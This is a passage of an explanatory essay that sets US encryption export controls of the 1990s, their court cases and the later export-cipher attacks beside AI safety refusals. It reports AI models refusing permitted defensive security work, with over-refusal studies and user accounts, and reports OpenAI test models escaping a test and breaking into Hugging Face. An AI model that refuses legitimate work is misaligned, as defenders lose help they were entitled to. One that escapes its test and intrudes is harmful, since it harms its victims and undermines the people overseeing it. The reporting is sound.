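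When the two-year period expired at the end of 1998, the government dropped the requirement for a key-recovery plan. Companies could then export 56-bit products to most countries after a single review. They could also sell stronger encryption to more kinds of approved customers, including insurers, medical organisations and online merchants in many countries.

### The January 2000 rule

The largest change came on 14 January 2000, when the Commerce Department removed the limits on key length for most exports and stopped requiring key recovery. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in any country except the seven under embargo. They could also sell foreign governments "retail" products, which ordinary customers could buy in shops or online.

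The department also exempted source code that its author made freely available to the public. Programmers could post the code online without a review or a licence, but they had to notify the department and send it a copy or the internet address. They still could not knowingly send the code to an embargoed country, but posting it on a public website did not in itself count as doing so, even though people in those countries might download it.

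Companies still had to submit most new products for review before exporting them, and report some sales afterwards. They also needed a licence to sell non-retail products to many foreign governments. The government had stopped trying to keep strong encryption from ordinary foreign users, but it could still learn about new products and block sales to some customers.

### The PGP investigation

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, where people outside the United States could download it. By 1993 Zimmermann was under criminal investigation for possibly breaking the export laws.

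The National Research Council thought officials were probably less worried about PGP than about how many people might use it, since two copies abroad would not endanger national security but 20 million might. Export law did not mention the number of users, so the government had to rely on the law's general ban on unlicensed exports. In January 1996 the Justice Department closed the investigation without filing charges. No court ruled on whether Zimmermann or anyone else had illegally exported PGP.

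### What the courts decided

Three other people challenged the controls directly, arguing that source code is protected speech.

Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with encryption programs printed in it. The State Department allowed him to export the book but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Officials distinguished between the two because typing in the code takes effort and introduces errors, which puts one more obstacle in an adversary's way. Critics ridiculed the distinction because terrorists could type in the code themselves.

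In March 1996 a federal district court in Washington ruled against Karn. It held that the law did not allow courts to review the decision to treat the disk as a munition. It also rejected his free-speech claim, reasoning that even if the code was speech, the government was controlling it for what it could do on a computer, not for the ideas in it. Karn appealed, but by then Clinton had moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list. In January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules, without deciding the constitutional question.

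Daniel Bernstein's legal challenge was more successful, at least for a while. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and in 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for the program, a paper about it and a set of instructions in plain English. He sued in 1995, and the department then said the paper was exempt. District Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for him three times in 1996 and 1997, but her order against the Commerce Department was on hold while the government appealed.

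On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher held that the rules on source code were a "prior restraint", meaning that people had to get official permission before speaking. She objected to the licensing procedure because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, they had no deadline once an application reached the president, and no court could review their final decision. The court also found that it could not separate the rules on source code from those on other encryption products, so the decision threatened the controls as a whole.

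Judge Myron Bright, who was in the majority, agreed with Fletcher's result but saw merit in the dissent's view that source code is often not expressive, according to the legal site Internet Library. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

This decision never took effect, although people often cite it as settled law. The Department of Justice's June press release, *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), stated that the controls were still in force while the government asked for a new hearing. On 30 September, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999), the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the May opinion.

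That rehearing never took place. After the January 2000 rule, the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein continued to challenge the remaining controls, and the government eventually assured the court that it would not enforce parts of them, as McCullagh (2003) reported. Patel dismissed the case in October 2003 without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) quotes her as writing that Bernstein could return if there was ever "a concrete threat of enforcement" against him.

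Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that such code was mainly functional, more like a device than an essay. On 4 April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed that decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

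The Sixth Circuit left the export controls in place. It accepted that national security could justify some limits on code and told the district court to reconsider Junger's claims under the new rules. Junger, quoted in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, called the decision in his case the leading one on whether programs are protected speech, because the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion in Bernstein's case.

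## What the encryption controls achieved and what they cost

The encryption controls did much of what officials wanted, though people who cite them in debates about AI usually call them a failure. These critics argue that foreigners got strong encryption anyway, while American companies and law-abiding users suffered. The companies and users did suffer, but for years the controls also kept strong encryption out of most copies of the world's most popular software, including copies that Americans used. It is much harder to tell how long a delay this caused and what intelligence agencies gained from it.

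### Weaker encryption by default

Some of the best evidence that the controls worked comes from two of their critics, Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, who both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems when they wrote a history of the controls. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) call export control "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption, both abroad and in the United States, and they think the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

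The government had much less success in controlling ideas. The NSA had hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on cryptographic research, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for an opinion. Officials could still control products, which mattered more. Strong encryption methods were published, but hardly anyone would add one to a word processor themselves. Diffie and Landau point out that security works best when programmers build it in from the start, and that customers almost never buy a system just because it is secure. Most people therefore used whatever encryption came with their software.

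The National Research Council also concluded in 1996 that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies sold general software with encryption built in, so nobody replaced the strong American products that the controls kept off the market. The committee thought the controls had also held back common standards, which would have helped encryption spread.

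The FBI admitted to the committee that the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption even inside the United States. In their 1996 study of the software market, the Commerce Department and the NSA conceded that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general software, a finding quoted in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999).

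The controls' forty years of success were less impressive than they sound, because it isn't hard to stop companies from selling something that few civilians want. Diffie and Landau themselves say that encryption was almost entirely a military technology after the Second World War. The controls faced their first serious test when businesses began connecting their computers to one another, and from then on the government had to make repeated concessions.

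### What intelligence agencies gained

The United States meant the controls to keep strong encryption away from the people and governments whose messages it wanted to read. They could not keep it from the most powerful targets. The National Research Council found that major powers tended to develop their own encryption, and that some foreign targets already used systems that were unbreakable in practice. It expected small companies and the governments of poorer countries to depend more on products they could buy, so the controls probably helped most against targets with modest resources.

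A 40-bit limit allowed encryption that an intelligence agency could break and most criminals couldn't, but even this encryption would have caused the agency serious trouble if many people had used it. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. In 1992 a personal computer needed about a month to find a 40-bit key. An agency could do much better, but it still couldn't decrypt every message just to see whether it was interesting. If only a few people encrypt their messages, the agency can record a message simply because it is encrypted, but if even a few percent of the world's traffic is encrypted, there is too much to record.

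The agencies gained more from traffic that wasn't encrypted at all than from weak encryption. Supporters of the controls told the National Research Council that a significant share of intercepted traffic worldwide was unencrypted. The council's committee accepted that the controls had contributed to this, but it didn't estimate how many messages the agencies could read as a result. Officials described the benefit in general terms, and most of the cases that could have proved it were secret.

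Events after 2000 suggest that the agencies could manage without the strictest controls. A few weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for new limits on encryption, but he dropped the idea when neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him. Diffie and Landau say there was no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks. They also argue that agencies learned more about terrorists from traffic analysis, the study of who contacts whom and from where, than from the content of calls. These events are only weak evidence about the 1990s, because by 2001 the agencies had had years to adapt, and one purpose of the controls was to gain them that time.

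The January 2000 rule also protected some of the agencies' most valuable sources. Products designed to secure large communications networks did not count as "retail", so they stayed under tighter control. Diffie and Landau describe national communication systems as the main target of American interception and call the rule "a clever compromise" between the needs of business and intelligence.

### Why nobody can measure the delay

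To measure the delay, a researcher would need to know how quickly encryption would have spread without the controls. The United States does not show this, because although no law limited the use of encryption there, many Americans were using software that its makers had weakened for export. The National Research Council found that few Americans used encryption. If people everywhere simply didn't care about it, the controls changed little. The council's committee thought that indifference and the controls were both to blame and did not try to separate their effects.

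Comparing countries doesn't help much in measuring the controls' effects, because Denmark had no export controls on encryption but Danes used the same American browsers and operating systems as everyone else. Comparing the years before and after January 2000 doesn't work well either, because online shopping and banking were growing quickly and gave people new reasons to want encryption.

Encryption is also useful only to people whose correspondents have it too. The National Research Council compared it to the fax machine, which sold slowly until enough people owned one and then spread quickly. If encryption was close to that point in the early 1990s, a small obstacle could have delayed it for years. If it was still far away, even strict controls would have made little difference. Diffie and Landau add that encryption required heavy spending on infrastructure before most of the benefits appeared.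 The controls can't have been the only obstacle, because after the government had lifted most of the limits, Diffie and Landau wrote that encryption still protected only a "minuscule" share of the world's communications.

The delay in a single product is easier to estimate. By early 1996 Netscape was selling Americans and Canadians a browser with 128-bit encryption, but most foreign customers could not legally get it until January 2000, nearly four years later. From 1997, though, foreigners could use strong encryption with banks that had special certificates. This estimate covers only the supply of one company's browser. Many people would have made little use of strong encryption in 1996, and some who wanted it badly could get it elsewhere.

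### Counting foreign products

Critics of the controls often answered officials by counting foreign encryption products. In May 1999, Hoffman and colleagues found 805 of them from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in the survey's December 1997 version. At least 167 used methods with longer keys than 56-bit DES, and many of the others used DES itself. After examining some of the products, the researchers thought foreign and American ones were about equally good on average.

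The survey had some connections to the campaign against the controls. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that wanted looser export rules, paid for part of it, and two of its five authors worked for an American security company. The researchers had also set out to find new foreign products, so some of the increase since 1997 may be due to a better search.

Still, the survey is good evidence that a determined foreign buyer could get strong encryption. Some foreign companies even sold products that made up for the weak encryption in American software. Baltimore Technologies, based in Britain and Ireland, offered WebSecure for websites whose customers had export browsers. It sent the browser's traffic through a separate program that used 128-bit encryption, so a bank could protect its customers before the United States changed its export rules.

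A list of products doesn't show how many people used them or whether they were secure. Trusted Information Systems, which ran the earlier survey, had brochures for every product on its list in 1996 but had obtained fewer than 10% of the products.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the exercise seventeen years later. They found 865 products in 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Germany had the most after the United States, with 112. They relied mostly on the makers' websites and found nothing in the marketing material to suggest that foreign products were worse. They also pointed out that both of the latest US encryption standards were designed abroad.

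They were arguing against a different policy, a law that would force American companies to design their products so that police could read encrypted data. Criminals could avoid such a law by switching to a foreign product, and 44% of the foreign products were free. Some products would also be difficult to suppress. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, but other programmers used its published code to continue it in at least three versions, based in France, Germany and Tanzania.

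The 1999 survey couldn't have shown that export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world, as Schneier and colleagues say it did, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the restrictions. The controls may even have increased the number of foreign products by keeping American competitors out. Availability is also different from use. Schneier and colleagues note that the United States still made the most widely used products in 2016, and they expected a law on American products mainly to affect people who didn't care enough to switch. The export controls likewise had a large effect on what people used, unless they went looking for strong encryption.

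The controls also needed foreign governments' cooperation to last. In 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But each country could decide how to apply the agreement. After reports about ECHELON, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications, many Europeans suspected the United States of spying on their companies. Diffie and Landau say this turned European governments towards strong encryption as a defence against American intelligence. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it was ending export controls on encryption among its members and close partners.

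### How quickly the keys fell

People who used export-grade encryption had much less protection than they may have assumed. The National Research Council reported that in 1995 and 1996, researchers needed eight days to find a 40-bit key. Officials maintained that 56-bit DES was much safer. According to the EFF, they claimed that decrypting one message would take months on computer networks worth millions of dollars.

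The EFF disproved this by building a DES-cracking machine from an ordinary personal computer and a large number of custom chips. The project cost less than $250,000, mostly for research and design, so another machine would have been cheaper. In July 1998 the machine found a key in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet. Diffie thought the machine was a greater threat than the network, because nobody could secretly recruit that many volunteers to read someone else's messages.

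The EFF reported a speed of more than 88 billion keys a second, while the machine's designers, on a page hosted by the chip company Rambus, give more than 92 billion. A speed of 90 billion is a reasonable round figure. To find how long the machine would take to try every key of a given length, divide the number of possible keys by that speed. For a 56-bit key, the calculation is

$$\frac{2^{56}}{9 \times 10^{10}} \approx 800{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

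or a little over nine days. The same calculation for all three lengths gives:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 9.3 days |
| 128 bits | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ years |

On average, a search has to try half the possible keys. The EFF was lucky to find its key after trying about a quarter of them. Such luck would not help with a 128-bit key, because even a machine a billion times faster than the EFF's would need about 120 billion years to try every key, several times the age of the universe.

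The 40-bit figure also shows why widespread encryption, even if weak, worried intelligence agencies. At an average of six seconds per key, the machine could open about 14,000 messages a day, enough to read one company's mail but far too few to search all the traffic on a satellite link.

EFF's *Cracking DES* reports that six months later, in January 1999, the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers set a new record by finding another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. By then companies could export 56-bit products to most countries, but a determined attacker could break this encryption within days.

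These public demonstrations don't show how often criminals or foreign spies broke export-grade encryption to steal real data. The National Research Council did hear about one theft in which the controls played a part. Intruders copied paper documents and computer files at a multinational company's customer support offices in China. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it difficult to install encryption there. A Chinese company owned the site, so it did not qualify for the easier terms that officials gave to American-controlled firms.

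### Who lost money and who lost protection

Estimates of lost sales varied widely. A survey cited by the Software Publishers Association found $160 million in known losses for 1993. Even the low end of the Business Software Alliance's estimate of revenue at risk, from the same year, was nearly 40 times as high. The Computer Systems Policy Project, another industry group, estimated that by 2000 American companies could lose $3 billion to $6 billion a year in sales of encryption products and another $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of the computer systems that went with them.

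The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Known losses include only sales that a company can prove it lost because of the controls, while revenue at risk includes sales it might lose in the future. The value of each sale is also uncertain. If a foreign company rejects an American office program because its encryption is weak, the seller loses the price of the whole program, even though the customer mainly wanted it for writing documents. Some customers never asked American companies for a bid, and nobody could tell whether the reason was the export rules or the price.

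The National Research Council thought the affected market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year and would grow. Some companies suffered badly. The Software Publishers Association told the council's committee that one had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES products to a foreign firm. Small companies had no lawyers to guide them through the licensing process, and the committee thought they were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products.

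Foreign competitors gained some of what American companies lost. One example, which Hoffman and colleagues quote from a 1998 report by a government advisory committee, is Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. Brokat entered the market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Four years later it had half of the European market for internet banking software. By then encryption accounted for 10% or less of its revenue, because customers who came for security had stayed for other products.

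Industry groups warned that the controls could make the United States lose its lead in software, but it kept its lead in encryption, at least. In 2016 Schneier and colleagues found 304 American encryption products, far more than in any other country. The government may have relaxed the rules just in time, or the threat may have been smaller than the companies claimed. The losses are hard to measure for the same reason the delay is.

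The controls left buyers of weakened software, American as well as foreign, with less protection, though most of them were of no interest to any intelligence agency. The controls even affected security tools that officials had meant to leave alone. Kerberos, for instance, checks users' identities when they log in. Because it could also encrypt their connections, most of the sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code to avoid breaking the law, which disabled the identity checks too. The export rules exempted software that only checked identity, but many companies didn't know about the exemption or didn't trust it.

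The controls also hurt the government as a customer. The armed forces wanted to save money by using more commercial software, but companies had little reason to put strong encryption in products they could not export. Diffie and Landau give this as one reason the government changed its policy.

### Obsolete export options on modern servers

The controls kept causing damage long after companies stopped needing export versions. In the 1990s a secure website had to work with both American browsers, which used strong encryption, and export browsers, which used weak encryption. The protocol for secure connections, now called TLS, therefore let the browser and server agree on an encryption method at the start of a connection. Fifteen years after the January 2000 rule, many servers still accepted the export methods. In 2015 and 2016 researchers found three ways to exploit those methods.

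The first attack, FREAK, involved RSA, a common method for sending the key that protects a connection. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) explains that protocol designers could weaken RSA for export by using a shorter key, but the browser and server then needed a complicated opening exchange to choose which key to use. An attacker on the same network could change the browser's opening message to request export encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest the export rules had allowed, and some modern browsers accepted it because of a programming error. Computers had become fast enough to break a key of that length, so the attacker could read the connection.

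Logjam, also from 2015, was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method for agreeing on a key. It exploited a weakness in the protocol itself, so even a browser without programming errors could end up using a 512-bit export key.

The third attack, DROWN, works even if the victim's browser never accepts weak encryption. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, used an obsolete protocol called SSLv2 to decrypt modern connections. When a browser opens the kind of connection they attacked, it makes up a secret, encrypts it with the server's RSA key and sends it. Anyone who recovers the secret can read the rest of the connection. The attack has five steps:

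1. The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections, including the encrypted secrets.
2. The attacker alters some of the encrypted secrets and sends them to the server as if opening SSLv2 connections with export encryption. RSA allows someone to multiply a hidden number by a known one without decrypting it, so the attacker knows how each altered secret relates to the original.
3. If an altered secret happens to have the right format, the server uses its last five bytes, or 40 bits, as the secret part of a key and sends a reply encrypted with that key.
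4. The attacker tries every possible 40-bit value until one fits the reply. This reveals the last five bytes of the altered secret.
5. By repeating this with further alterations, the attacker narrows down the original secret until only one possibility remains.

The attacker has to make about 40,000 connections to the server and test about $2^{50}$ keys, which equals searching all 40-bit keys roughly a thousand times. The researchers did this in under eight hours on rented computers, for $440. They could expect to decrypt only one of the 1,000 recorded connections, but that may be enough if it contains a password.

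Aviram and colleagues found that 33% of all servers offering secure web connections, or about 11.5 million, were vulnerable, as were 22% of those with certificates that browsers trust. Only 17% of the servers accepted SSLv2. The other vulnerable servers shared an RSA key with a machine that did, such as an old email server. An administrator could therefore have removed every obsolete option from a website and still left it open to attack.

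A faster version of DROWN took less than a minute on an ordinary computer and worked against 26% of servers. It relied on a programming error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, so the export rules contributed less to it. The general version depended directly on the 40-bit limit, since nobody could have searched all 128-bit keys.

Aviram (2016) concluded in a conference talk that export encryption weakens modern protocols, and named FREAK and Logjam as further examples. The US government wasn't solely responsible, since programmers kept the old options so that old software would continue to work, and administrators didn't turn them off. SSLv2 also had serious flaws of its own. In 1996 David Wagner and Bruce Schneier described several attacks on it, which they expected to become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting the protocol. About six million servers still accepted it twenty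 years later.

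## Whether safety refusals stop defenders from working

The encryption controls left many law-abiding people with weaker protection than they could have had. Advocates of open models say refusals now also leave defenders less protected. Their main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when commercial AI models would not help the company work out what an intruder had done.

### The Hugging Face investigation

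The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July. The language models Hugging Face uses to sort its security alerts detected signs of the attack. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the system ranked the alerts too low, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was under way. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and published a detailed timeline on 27 July.

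The company reconstructed the intrusion partly from the intruder's own logs. While fighting off the attack, staff had recovered some of them from an outside server that the intruder was using as a base. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline's count of about 17,600 separate actions, far too many to reconstruct by hand.

Hugging Face first sent the logs, including attack code, to hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company did not name the models in its first disclosure but identified them in the timeline as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. According to noze, the safeguards treated reverse engineering an exploit the same as launching one.

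The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version of it on its own servers. The intruder had encrypted many of its instructions, and the model helped decipher most of them. Hugging Face says AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. This claim compares AI with the usual way of working, so it isn't evidence that GLM-5.2 did better than a hosted model that didn't refuse would have.

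On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had escaped from a test and carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and switched off the filters it applies to customers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI connected the test to the intrusion only on 20 July, after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

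Hugging Face wrote that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while safeguards blocked Hugging Face's own work. That was accurate, but the attacker later turned out to be a developer's test system rather than a criminal with a downloaded model. Neither safeguards on customer accounts nor a ban on open-weight models would have stopped it.

The refusals also seem to have done limited harm. Hugging Face recovered the logs while it was already stopping the intrusion, so the refusals probably slowed the investigation without giving the intruder more time inside. *The safety penalty*, by Cisco's security research group, Talos, says switching models delayed the response, but doesn't say by how much. A slow investigation can still be dangerous, because an intruder can return using any stolen key the team hasn't yet found and replaced.

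Even with a model that did not refuse their requests, Hugging Face staff could not tell test code the intruder had scattered from real hidden malware, so the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident for security chiefs, reports this in an article for SANS, a security training institute.

### Whether vetted access would have been enough

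Hugging Face sent providers feedback but did not ask them to drop their safeguards. By 21 July, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its vetted access programme, which now covers incident response and malware analysis. A model available through the programme could probably have read the logs, but Hugging Face joined only after turning to GLM-5.2, so the incident did not test this.

Lee recommends that defenders test an open-weight model before an incident rather than count on getting an exception approved. That takes preparation, since a team needs suitable servers and people who can run the model. Cisco Talos points out that Hugging Face could switch to an open model in the middle of an investigation because hosting such models is its business, and that most organisations could not. A company that prepares before an incident can also apply for vetted access, which is usually cheaper than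 buying servers.

Lee has a better argument against relying on vetted access alone. Even approved users may run into refusals, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. A team that finds this out during an attack will want an alternative.

Confidentiality was a secondary concern for Hugging Face in this case. It tried hosted models first, so it was willing to let an outside company see the logs, and it called keeping the data in-house a "second benefit". A hospital or a defence contractor might not have been free to share its logs. Vetted access can also increase the exposure. Anthropic has required companies whose data it normally doesn't keep to set up a separate workspace for vetted work, where it does keep their data.

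Some of this risk is temporary, because a stolen password is no longer sensitive once the team has replaced it. Customer records and details of the internal network stay sensitive. To remove the secrets from its logs before sending them, a team would first have to find them all, and Hugging Face was using AI partly to learn which credentials the intruder had touched. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to OpenAI, it would also have given the evidence to the company whose models had broken in, a risk that nobody could have foreseen.

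DeGrazia adds in *When Frontier Models Say No* that local models can cost less when investigators have a lot of data to process, and that they aren't subject to a provider's rate limits. DeGrazia teaches a course on using local models in investigations, and so has an interest in recommending them, but still advises against using only local models.

### Refusals in a student competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues tried to measure how often models refuse legitimate defensive work. They used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. They counted every prompt as legitimate because the competition was a sanctioned event.

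Of the three models tested, all released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 6.6%. Refusal rates also varied a lot with the content of the prompt.

| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
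| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With both attack vocabulary and authorisation | 50.0% |
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Surprisingly, students who explained their role got more refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the explanation may mark a request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned that attackers often make the same claim. When the researchers removed the statements of authorisation, the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this drop may be due to chance, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on a second try.

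One of the reworded prompts asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused when the student said it was for a "competition try-out" but helped when the researchers called it a "challenge". Some of the prompts, including this one, were not obviously defensive, and a cautious reader might also have hesitated over it.

The comparison of vocabulary is not clear-cut, because prompts with different words often ask for different things. Someone who uses the word "exploit", for example, is more likely to be asking for one. Campbell and colleagues tested how well features of a prompt predicted refusals, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Attack vocabulary and statements of authorisation scored only 0.572, while a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. Refusals probably depended more on a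 prompt's overall resemblance to harmful requests than on particular words.

The refusal counts are also rough. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't help", and they also counted some warnings about misuse as refusals. In a check of 200 answers, this method flagged 50% as refusals, while human readers flagged 35%. The two agreed on 80% of the answers, so about a third of the answers flagged by the method were not refusals.

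Each test was also a single exchange, so nobody could rephrase the question or add context, as a student would. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats the refusal rates as illustrative, not as an estimate of how often incident responders lose access. It also cites a study in which AI agents could be led to treat attacks on websites as legitimate security testing. Providers therefore can't solve the problem just by believing users who say they are authorised.

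None of the models refused to help with log analysis, the same task on which Hugging Face met refusals. This is probably because Hugging Face's requests were full of real attack code, unlike a typical student's question about logs. The average refusal rate on ordinary prompts is therefore a poor guide to how often models refuse during a serious incident.

### Tests on models from 2026

Newer tests give mixed results. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ten computers that the researchers had broken into. Each model received copies of the disks and the security alerts, and had to work out what had happened and write a repair plan. The only reported refusals came from Claude Opus 4.7, which refused every attempt at a case involving a malicious software package that spread by itself and stole credentials. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, completed that case.

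On the other nine cases, Opus 4.7 had the best average scores, 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for planning repairs. GLM-5.1, an earlier version of the model Hugging Face used, scored 76.3% and 59.2% over all ten. If the refused case counts as zero, Opus 4.7 drops to 71.1% and 59.2%. A single refusal in ten cases was thus enough to cancel its lead, at least for someone who used no other model. (Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested.)

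Hosted models refused far more often in a test from November. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models three separate requests about each of 430 software flaws, most of them publicly known. The requests were to find and explain the flaw, to write a proof of concept that demonstrated it, and to write a complete exploit.

The researchers classified all the explanations as safe and all the exploits as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify, because some only crash a program while others nearly amount to an attack. Three security experts therefore scored each one from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that would leave an attacker less work to do. The researchers treated scores of 1 and 2 as safe, which made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. To check the scale, they gave two open-weight models working proofs of concept and asked for full exploits. With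 proofs that scored 4, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27.

Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit. They differed mainly in how they handled requests to explain a flaw. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how many requests of each kind four models accepted.

| Model | Explaining a flaw | Low-risk proofs of concept | Risky requests |
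|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A defender looking for flaws in their own code would therefore be refused much more often by some providers than by others. GPT-6 Astra refused only five of 430 such requests, so a hosted model can allow nearly all of this work while still blocking every exploit. Opus 5.5 refused about half. When it accepted a safe request, it succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the older Opus 4.8, so the users it refused could not use the better model for that work.

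Refusals of low-risk proofs of concept, by contrast, may be deliberate when a provider, such as Anthropic, reserves exploit development for vetted users. But a maintainer who wants to demonstrate a crash before fixing it still has to find another tool.

Provider filters caused 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. They were not always good at telling safe requests from risky ones. With Opus 4.8, refusals occurred on 93.0% of the low-risk proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the high-risk ones. Some filters also acted late. Opus 4.8 processed nearly 250,000 tokens (pieces of text) on average before a refusal, so a defender could wait a long time and then lose the work. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra produced working attack code before the refusal, so a late filter can also fail to stop an attacker.

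Saebo and colleagues also tried adding a reason for the request, such as working on the software's security team or having a client's permission. This made little difference to three of the five models. Opus 5.5 became less helpful, accepting between 37.0% and 50.7% of safe requests instead of 53.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra became easier to misuse. When the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment, it refused 20.8% of risky requests, down from 54.5%.

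The researchers ran each request only once, and two experts scoring the same proof of concept agreed only about half the time. These problems could change the figures for low-risk proofs of concept, but not the finding that five models refused all of them.

### Reports from users

Accounts from security staff suggest that wrongful refusals also affect everyday work. In *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes asking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review his team's own open-source project. One stopped early and the other proposed handing the work to a weaker model, so the team switched models. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* cites a SANS researcher whose incident response and basic forensics work was rerouted from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Box points out that security teams are not typical users, so their work is probably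 rerouted more often than Anthropic's overall figure of under 5% of sessions suggests.

Attackers sometimes have less trouble with safeguards than defenders do. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that safeguards on older models flagged only ten messages in more than 1,000 attacker sessions, but that the investigators ran into several blocks while building a tool to analyse those sessions.

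Wrongful refusals also happen outside cybersecurity. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused ordinary medical exam questions and requests to diagnose inherited metabolic diseases. Neither resembles the dangerous biology that Anthropic says its filter is meant to block, though the researchers could not tell whether that filter caused the refusals.

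Some practitioners accept strict guardrails at launch. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, Suiche, an engineer at the security startup Tolmo, says it is better to block too many people at first and "to relax the guardrails over time". Since then, providers have relaxed them mainly for vetted users. For everyone else, newer models have not been consistently less strict. GPT-6 Astra accepts more requests to explain flaws than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but GPT-6.1 Terra refused all 157 of the low-risk proofs of concept, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, refused only six.

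### Ways around a refusal

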